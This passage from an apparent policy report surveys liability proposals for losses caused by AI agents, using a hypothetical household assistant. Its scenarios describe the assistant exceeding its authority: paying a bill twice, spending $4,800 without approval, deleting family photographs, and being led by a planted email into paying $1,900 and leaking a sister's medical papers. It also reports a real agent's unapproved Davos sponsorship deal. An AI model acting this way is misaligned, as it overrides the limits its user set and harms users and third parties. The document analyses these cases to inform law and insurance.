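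Chan and colleagues describe a wider set of systems outside the agent, which they compare to traffic lights and emergency lanes. One is "identity binding", which links an agent to a person or company much as a number plate links a car to its keeper. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and reveal it only when needed, such as for a legal claim. The person or company named would not necessarily be liable for everything the agent did.

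Parts of these proposals now exist, mostly for payments. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* also covers research systems that link users, agents and permissions. One of them, VERA, can withdraw one user's permission from a shared agent without cutting off the other users. Michael and Roesner found no proposal that defined permissions precisely, enforced them without AI and required little effort from the user.

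*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way for third parties to trace an agent that carries no identifier. They place "canaries", distinctive pieces of text, where the agent will read them, and the AI vendor then searches its own records for the text to find the account. In tests on real agents, simple canaries were almost perfectly reliable when nobody was trying to hide. The method needs a vendor with records to search, so it would probably fail for a model running on somebody's own computer. It would also have been little help to the Philadelphia police, who did not know an agent had written to them.

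### Who holds the logs, and what keeping them costs

Under AP2, the shopping agent and the shop may be able to supply the checkout records in a dispute. The agent, the wallet provider, the card network and the payment processor may be able to supply the payment records. The specification doesn't list the user as a source of either, and it doesn't say how long anyone must keep the records or how to retrieve them. Maya may therefore have to ask the provider she is accusing for the records.

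In the EU and the UK, data protection law lets Maya request a copy of the personal data a company holds about her, usually free and within a month. That should cover her instructions and payments, but the company may withhold other people's data and doesn't have to explain the model's behaviour. Her sister has the same right if she can find out which company to ask. In the US, this right depends on the state, and where it doesn't exist, Maya may have to sue before a court orders disclosure.

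Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents authorised to act for users to keep real-time records of what they do. It would also direct NIST, the federal standards agency, to identify or develop standards for proving that a user had delegated authority to an agent. According to Fortune, the bill would not expressly require records that connect across companies. It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

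With OpenClaw, the logs may be stored on Maya's own computer. She can read them without asking anyone, but she could also change them, so a bank has less reason to trust them. A signed copy held elsewhere would be more convincing.

Detailed logs are also a privacy risk. A full log of version B would contain the sister's medical papers, which could then leak from the log. South and colleagues warn that a company confirming identities for many services could track which agents a person uses and where. Chan and colleagues add that identifiers could help attackers choose their targets and that less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers. AP2 reduces the exposure by having the agent reveal only the limits that each company needs to check. A log could similarly store a hash of a document instead of a copy, which would help prove which file the assistant sent.

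Deleting everything quickly would protect privacy but destroy evidence. Anthropic found the false police tip in its logs after 72 days, and European customers have up to 13 months to report an unauthorised payment. A provider could reasonably keep instructions, approvals and payment records for at least 13 months and delete the text of ordinary emails much sooner.

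## Proposals for dividing the loss

A complete record of what Maya allowed and what her assistant did does not settle who should pay. Existing American law often leaves the loss with her. Lawyers, economists, computer scientists and state legislators have proposed other rules, most of which would make a company bear the $4,800 loss in version C. The proposals differ more over the deleted photographs.

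### Strict liability when the agent leaves the plan

An employer is usually liable for harm an employee does on the job, but not if the employee has gone off on business of their own, which American lawyers call a frolic. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) applies this rule to an AI agent that replaces its user's goal with another one. The user would not be liable for what the agent does on its frolic. The developer would be strictly liable, because it built an agent that could do this without checking with anyone.

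Sometimes the agent pursues the user's goal by a means the user never approved. Yao compares this user to someone who hires an independent contractor and is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. The developer or deployer may be liable instead, for leaving out a spending cap or a confirmation step. To tell the two situations apart, a court would check the agent's log for a chain of ordinary steps from the user's goal to the harmful act.

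Yao's main example is Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao treats the sponsorship as an unapproved way of pursuing a goal that Heyneman did have, since a general request for access to Davos should not authorise a five-figure commitment.

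Version C works the same way, and version A probably does too, since paying the electricity bill was part of what Maya wanted. In version B, sending her sister's medical papers to a stranger has nothing to do with paying bills, so the developer would be strictly liable for the leak. The $1,900 is harder to classify, because in the log a payment to a supposed plumber looks like another household bill. Maya might then have to show that the provider left out a reasonable safeguard. It seems odd to apply different rules to two losses from the same email.

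The Rhode Island General Assembly's bill *H 8052* (2026) bases its standard on how a person would have behaved, not on the user's plan. A developer would be liable, however careful it was, if its AI did something that would be negligent, an intentional wrong or a crime if an adult human did it. But the developer would not be liable if the harm resulted from the intent or negligence of the user or of a company that had modified the AI. The previous year's version, *H 5224* (2025), covered only injuries to people who weren't users, so it could have helped Maya's sister but not Maya.

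The 2026 bill fits household agents badly. It defines the developer as whoever trained or fine-tuned the model. If a different company builds the agent and carelessly leaves out a spending check, the model developer is not liable under the bill. Maya then has to sue the agent provider for ordinary negligence, and that claim may fail because she lost only money. In version D, her own carelessness with the approvals setting could defeat her claim under the bill entirely, even if the provider should have kept the photographs recoverable.

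TechNet (2026), a trade association of technology companies, told the state's House Judiciary Committee that liability regardless of care "removes the incentive for investment in safety measures". The opposite seems more likely, because a developer that pays for every loss saves money by preventing losses. A better objection is that a model's original developer has little or no control over how others use it (Rhode Island Business Coalition, 2026). TechNet also fears that people would stop publishing open models. This is a good reason not to make the model developer pay for a missing spending check, but it doesn't excuse an agent provider that chose to let its software move money.

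### A human standard for software without intentions

Many legal rules depend on what a defendant intended or knew. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, worry that companies could escape such rules by using software, which has no intentions in the human sense. They would instead hold the people and organisations behind the software to an objective standard, usually reasonableness. They argue that using an AI in place of a person should not reduce the care anyone owes.

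Legal liability sometimes depends on a person's actual state of mind, in order to protect freedom. People who feared a lawsuit over every honest mistake might not speak up when they had something worth saying. Ayres and Balkin see no such reason to protect software.

Maya's assistant does badly by this standard. A reasonable bookkeeper would notice that a bill had already been paid, would ask before spending $4,800, and would not send a client's medical papers to a stranger. A reasonable helper asked to clear space would not delete the family photographs first.

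It is less clear who is responsible for the assistant. Ayres and Balkin place duties on those who design, train or host an AI, but they also hold its users responsible for its risks. A household user might therefore owe something to her sister in version B. Users also have to take reasonable care in instructing the software and checking its work, at least until it becomes reliable enough to trust. Several parties can fall short of this standard, and it does not determine how much each should pay.

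Another difficulty is that the industry may influence what counts as reasonable. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes an English rule under which a professional is not negligent if a responsible body of professional opinion accepts what they did. If no provider checked for repeated payments, that rule might protect them all. American courts defer less to custom. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another tugboat case, Learned Hand's court held tug owners liable for not having working radios aboard, although most of the industry did not supply them.

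### What agency law can lend

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) also looks to the law on human agents but warns against copying all of it. A principal's liability for an agent's wrongs often depends on how much control the principal had. Applying that rule to software would reward operators for controlling their agents less.

Kolt would instead divide liability according to each party's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to remedy it. The first criterion resembles the least-cost avoider test. Kolt also finds two rules from agency law useful. A principal is liable for acts within the authority it gave the agent, and for carelessness in choosing, training or supervising the agent. A similar rule for AI could make the companies that design, deploy and supervise it liable.

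Under this approach, the provider should bear the loss in version C, because the payment was outside the assistant's authority and the provider could have blocked it. The provider should probably also bear the loss in version A, and the developers together in version B. In version D, Maya and the provider would share the loss, because Maya gave the authority and could have kept a backup, but the provider could have kept deleted files recoverable.

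Kolt's two criteria can point to different parties. OpenClaw's volunteers could add a check on payments but may have no money to compensate anyone, while a bank has plenty of money but may have had no way to spot the mistake. Giving too much weight to resources would make the wealthiest company pay just because of its wealth.

Some writers propose making the AI itself a legal person. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues that using agency principles to attribute the AI's conduct to people and companies achieves the same practical result. That seems right in Maya's case, because she needs a defendant with money.

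### Loyalty

An assistant can also work competently but serve the interests of someone other than the user. A duty of loyalty would require the provider to run the assistant in the user's interest and avoid conflicts of interest. Ayres and Balkin would hold a company that uses AI for fiduciary work, such as managing a client's money, to the highest standard of care. They cite Balkin's earlier argument that digital companies owe fiduciary duties to the people whose data they collect.

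A duty of loyalty alone does little to settle who bears the loss in versions A to D, because the provider gains nothing from a bill paid twice or a deleted photograph. Maya could rely on it in version C only if it came with a legal agent's other duties, such as the duty to obey instructions.

The duty of loyalty would matter if Maya used her bank's own assistant and it never mentioned better interest rates elsewhere. On savings of $10,000, that could cost her over $300 a year without any unauthorised payment or technical error. This duty is the most likely of the proposals here to give her a claim. But a court would struggle to tell a biased assistant from a mediocre one, and it is unclear how far a company would have to go in recommending its competitors.

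### A list of duties for each party

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, start from the dispute over whether platforms may shut out their customers' agents. They propose that independent experts certify agents, and that platforms should not be able to refuse a certified agent merely because it is software. Each party would then have its own responsibilities:

- The agent provider answers for acts outside the user's permission, unsafe automation, privacy breaches and missing logs.
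- The platform answers for shutting out certified agents arbitrarily and for careless security.
- The account holder answers for fraudulent instructions, misuse and knowingly overriding required warnings.
- The certifier answers for grossly negligent or corrupt reviews.

The provider clearly pays in version C and for the medical papers in version B. It probably also pays for the $1,900 and the double payment, which would count as unsafe automation. In version D, who pays depends on whether Maya overrode a required warning. Zhang and Xu want extra confirmation before an agent deletes important data, so a provider that let her switch this confirmation off might have broken its own obligations.

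The list is clear and would be easy to put into a contract. But Zhang and Xu acknowledge that their economic model doesn't produce a unique liability rule, so the list is a suggestion that doesn't follow from the model. The list also doesn't explain how to split a loss when both the provider and the bank have failed, and it relies on a certification system that doesn't exist yet.

### Joint liability

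Under joint liability, which the EU already applies to defective products, Maya could collect the full $1,900 from either the agent provider or the model developer if both were liable. If the provider paid her and a court found it 70% responsible, it could recover $570 from the developer.

Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, supports this approach because it gives every company in the supply chain a reason to watch its risks. The group also expects courts to hold companies that deploy agents to something close to strict liability. According to MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?*, some state bills would make developers and deployers jointly liable, while others offer legal protection to companies that follow recognised risk management practices.

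Joint liability doesn't determine when a company is liable, so it has to be combined with one of the other rules. A large model developer might also end up insuring every small company that builds on its model. It could then refuse small customers or use its contracts to shift the cost back to them, as the Future of Life Institute says frontier developers already do.

### Insurance and compensation funds

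Someone can also promise in advance to cover the loss, whoever was at fault. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Agentic Risk Standard, a set of rules for holding and releasing money during an agent's task. The user and the provider sign an agreement defining success and failure. A third party holds the provider's fee in escrow until somebody has checked the work.

If the agent needs the user's own money before anyone can check the result, an underwriter can offer cover. It charges the user a premium and may require the provider to put up collateral. After a covered failure, the user recovers the loss up to an agreed limit. In the researchers' simulation, the premium is

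premium = p × (1 − c) × M × (1 + m)

where p is the estimated chance of failure, c the share of the payment that the collateral covers, M the amount of the payment and m the underwriter's margin for costs and profit. For a $1,900 payment with a 0.1% chance of failure, 10% collateral and a 25% margin, the premium is $2.14. If the payment goes wrong, $190 comes from the provider's collateral and $1,710 from the underwriter.

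An underwriter who underestimates p can lose a lot of money. If the true chance of failure is 1%, the underwriter can expect to pay out $17.10 for each $2.14 premium. Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, reports that the researchers see accurate pricing as the main bottleneck. Prompt injection makes pricing harder because one planted email could cause thousands of claims on the same day.

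The scheme could cover Maya's money in versions A to C if the agreement listed each kind of failure. It deals mainly with money, so it would probably not help with the photographs or the medical papers. A user who declines the cover has to accept the full risk, and someone in a hurry may accept it as readily as terms of service.

Some insurers are starting to cover AI liability, while others are moving to exclude it. Yao notes that HSB, part of Munich Re, launched AI liability insurance for small businesses in March 2026. But since January, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI, drafted by the data company Verisk, to businesses' general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has written a broader exclusion that also applies to professional liability, which could leave Maya's accountant without cover if it were in the accountant's policy. *Law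 at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) warns that strict liability for deployers would hold back the use of agents if businesses had no practical way to manage and insure the risk.

A public compensation fund could pay people whom no insurer covers, including Maya's sister. Yao thinks such funds, or compulsory insurance, work better than fault rules when the liable party has no money. However, if all providers pay the same levy into the fund, a careful provider can have higher total costs than a careless one. For example, one provider might spend $1 per user on checking new payees and cause $2 of losses per user, while another of equal size spends nothing and causes $10. With an equal levy of $6 per user, the careful provider's total cost is $7 per user and the careless one's is $6. If each provider's levy instead matches the losses it causes, the totals are $3 and $10.

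### The case for leaving the law alone

Technology companies mostly prefer existing law. NetChoice (2026), a trade association, told Illinois legislators that fraud and negligence law already deals with bad actors and that, unlike a defective brake pad, AI outputs cannot be fully predicted. Dickinson argues in a Harvard law journal that new technologies have prompted calls to "future proof" the law since the printing press, and that future technologies need protection from the law.

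This view has considerable merit. Air Canada lost its chatbot case without any special law on AI. Courts can adjust as agents change, whereas a statute may fit badly from the start, as Rhode Island's definition of a developer does. Contracts also let a customer choose a cheaper assistant with less protection, if she understands the choice.

But existing law works better for injuries and damaged property than for lost money, and it may leave Maya with most of the loss in version C. Regulators have not filled the gap. Better Markets points out that American banking agencies left agentic AI out of the model risk guidance they revised in April 2026.

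### Users who loosen the settings

Most of these proposals reduce what users can recover if they turned off a safeguard. If providers had to pay for every deletion after a user had switched approvals off, cautious users would share the cost through higher prices. Maya also knew better than the provider what her photographs were worth. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* goes further and suggests strict liability for users who lose control of an agent, by analogy with Britain's Animals Act 1971, which makes keepers liable for damage done by dangerous animals. Unlike someone who keeps a tiger, though, an ordinary user may not know that an assistant is dangerous.

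Under Yao's more careful test, choosing an autonomous mode should increase the user's share of the loss if her choice was informed, specific and in proportion to the risk. Using a general "off" switch would not authorize every serious act that followed. Maya would therefore bear more of the loss if the screen had warned her that the assistant might permanently delete files, and less if it had only offered "fewer interruptions".

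A court could also ask how much switching off approval requests raised the chance of the loss. Most people would presumably look carefully at a request to delete family photographs, so a request would probably have saved them, and it seems fair for Maya to bear a large share of the loss. But where users approve nearly everything, as Anthropic's testers did, switching the requests off adds less risk than it appears to, and the user's share should be smaller.

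### The proposals side by side

The table shows who would bear each loss in the United States. The entries for version A matter mainly for overdraft charges and similar costs, since the electricity company should return the $1,500.

| Proposal | A: bill paid twice | B: $1,900 and medical papers | C: $4,800 without asking | D: photographs deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for leaving the plan (Yao) | Provider, if it left out a check | Developers for the papers, probably also for the money | Provider | Shared, depending on the warning |
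| Strict liability of the model developer (Rhode Island bill) | Model developer, unless the provider or Maya was careless | Same as A | Same as A | Maya, if she was careless |
| Objective standard (Ayres and Balkin) | Provider | Developers, perhaps also Maya towards her sister | Provider | Shared |
| Prevention and resources (Kolt) | Provider | Developers | Provider | Shared |
| Duty of loyalty | No answer | No answer | Provider, if the duty includes obedience | No answer |
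| List of duties (Zhang and Xu) | Probably provider | Provider | Provider | Maya, if she overrode a required warning |
| Joint liability | Any liable company, in full | Any liable company, in full | Any liable company, in full | Any liable company, less Maya's share |
| Agentic Risk Standard (Hua and colleagues) | Underwriter and provider's collateral, if covered | The same for the money, nobody for the papers | Underwriter and provider's collateral, if covered | Probably Maya |
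| Existing law and contract | Mostly Maya | Bank possibly, otherwise mostly Maya | Mostly Maya | Mostly Maya |

The proposals outside the last row largely agree that a company should normally bear the loss in version C, because the software broke a limit the user had set. No proposal excuses the people behind the software on the ground that it acted independently. Most also depend on reliable logs, and Yao would count missing logs against whichever company controlled the logging.

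Some of the disagreements are about facts. Better data could show how often approvals prevent a loss, whether underwriters can price an agent's mistakes, and how much model developers can do about the way others use their models. The industry's warnings about strict liability would be much less convincing if insurance turned out to be cheap and accurately priced, and somewhat more convincing if one planted email could bankrupt an insurer.

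Other disagreements would remain even with perfect data. People differ on whether a company should pay more because it can afford to, and on whether an adult should be free to take a large risk in return for a cheaper assistant. They also differ on who should bear losses that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. In the earlier example, 400 users in a million still lost money each year after the provider had checked every new payee. Someone who thinks liability should follow fault would leave the loss with those 400, while someone who thinks those who benefit from a risky activity should share its costs would charge all the users $2 each.
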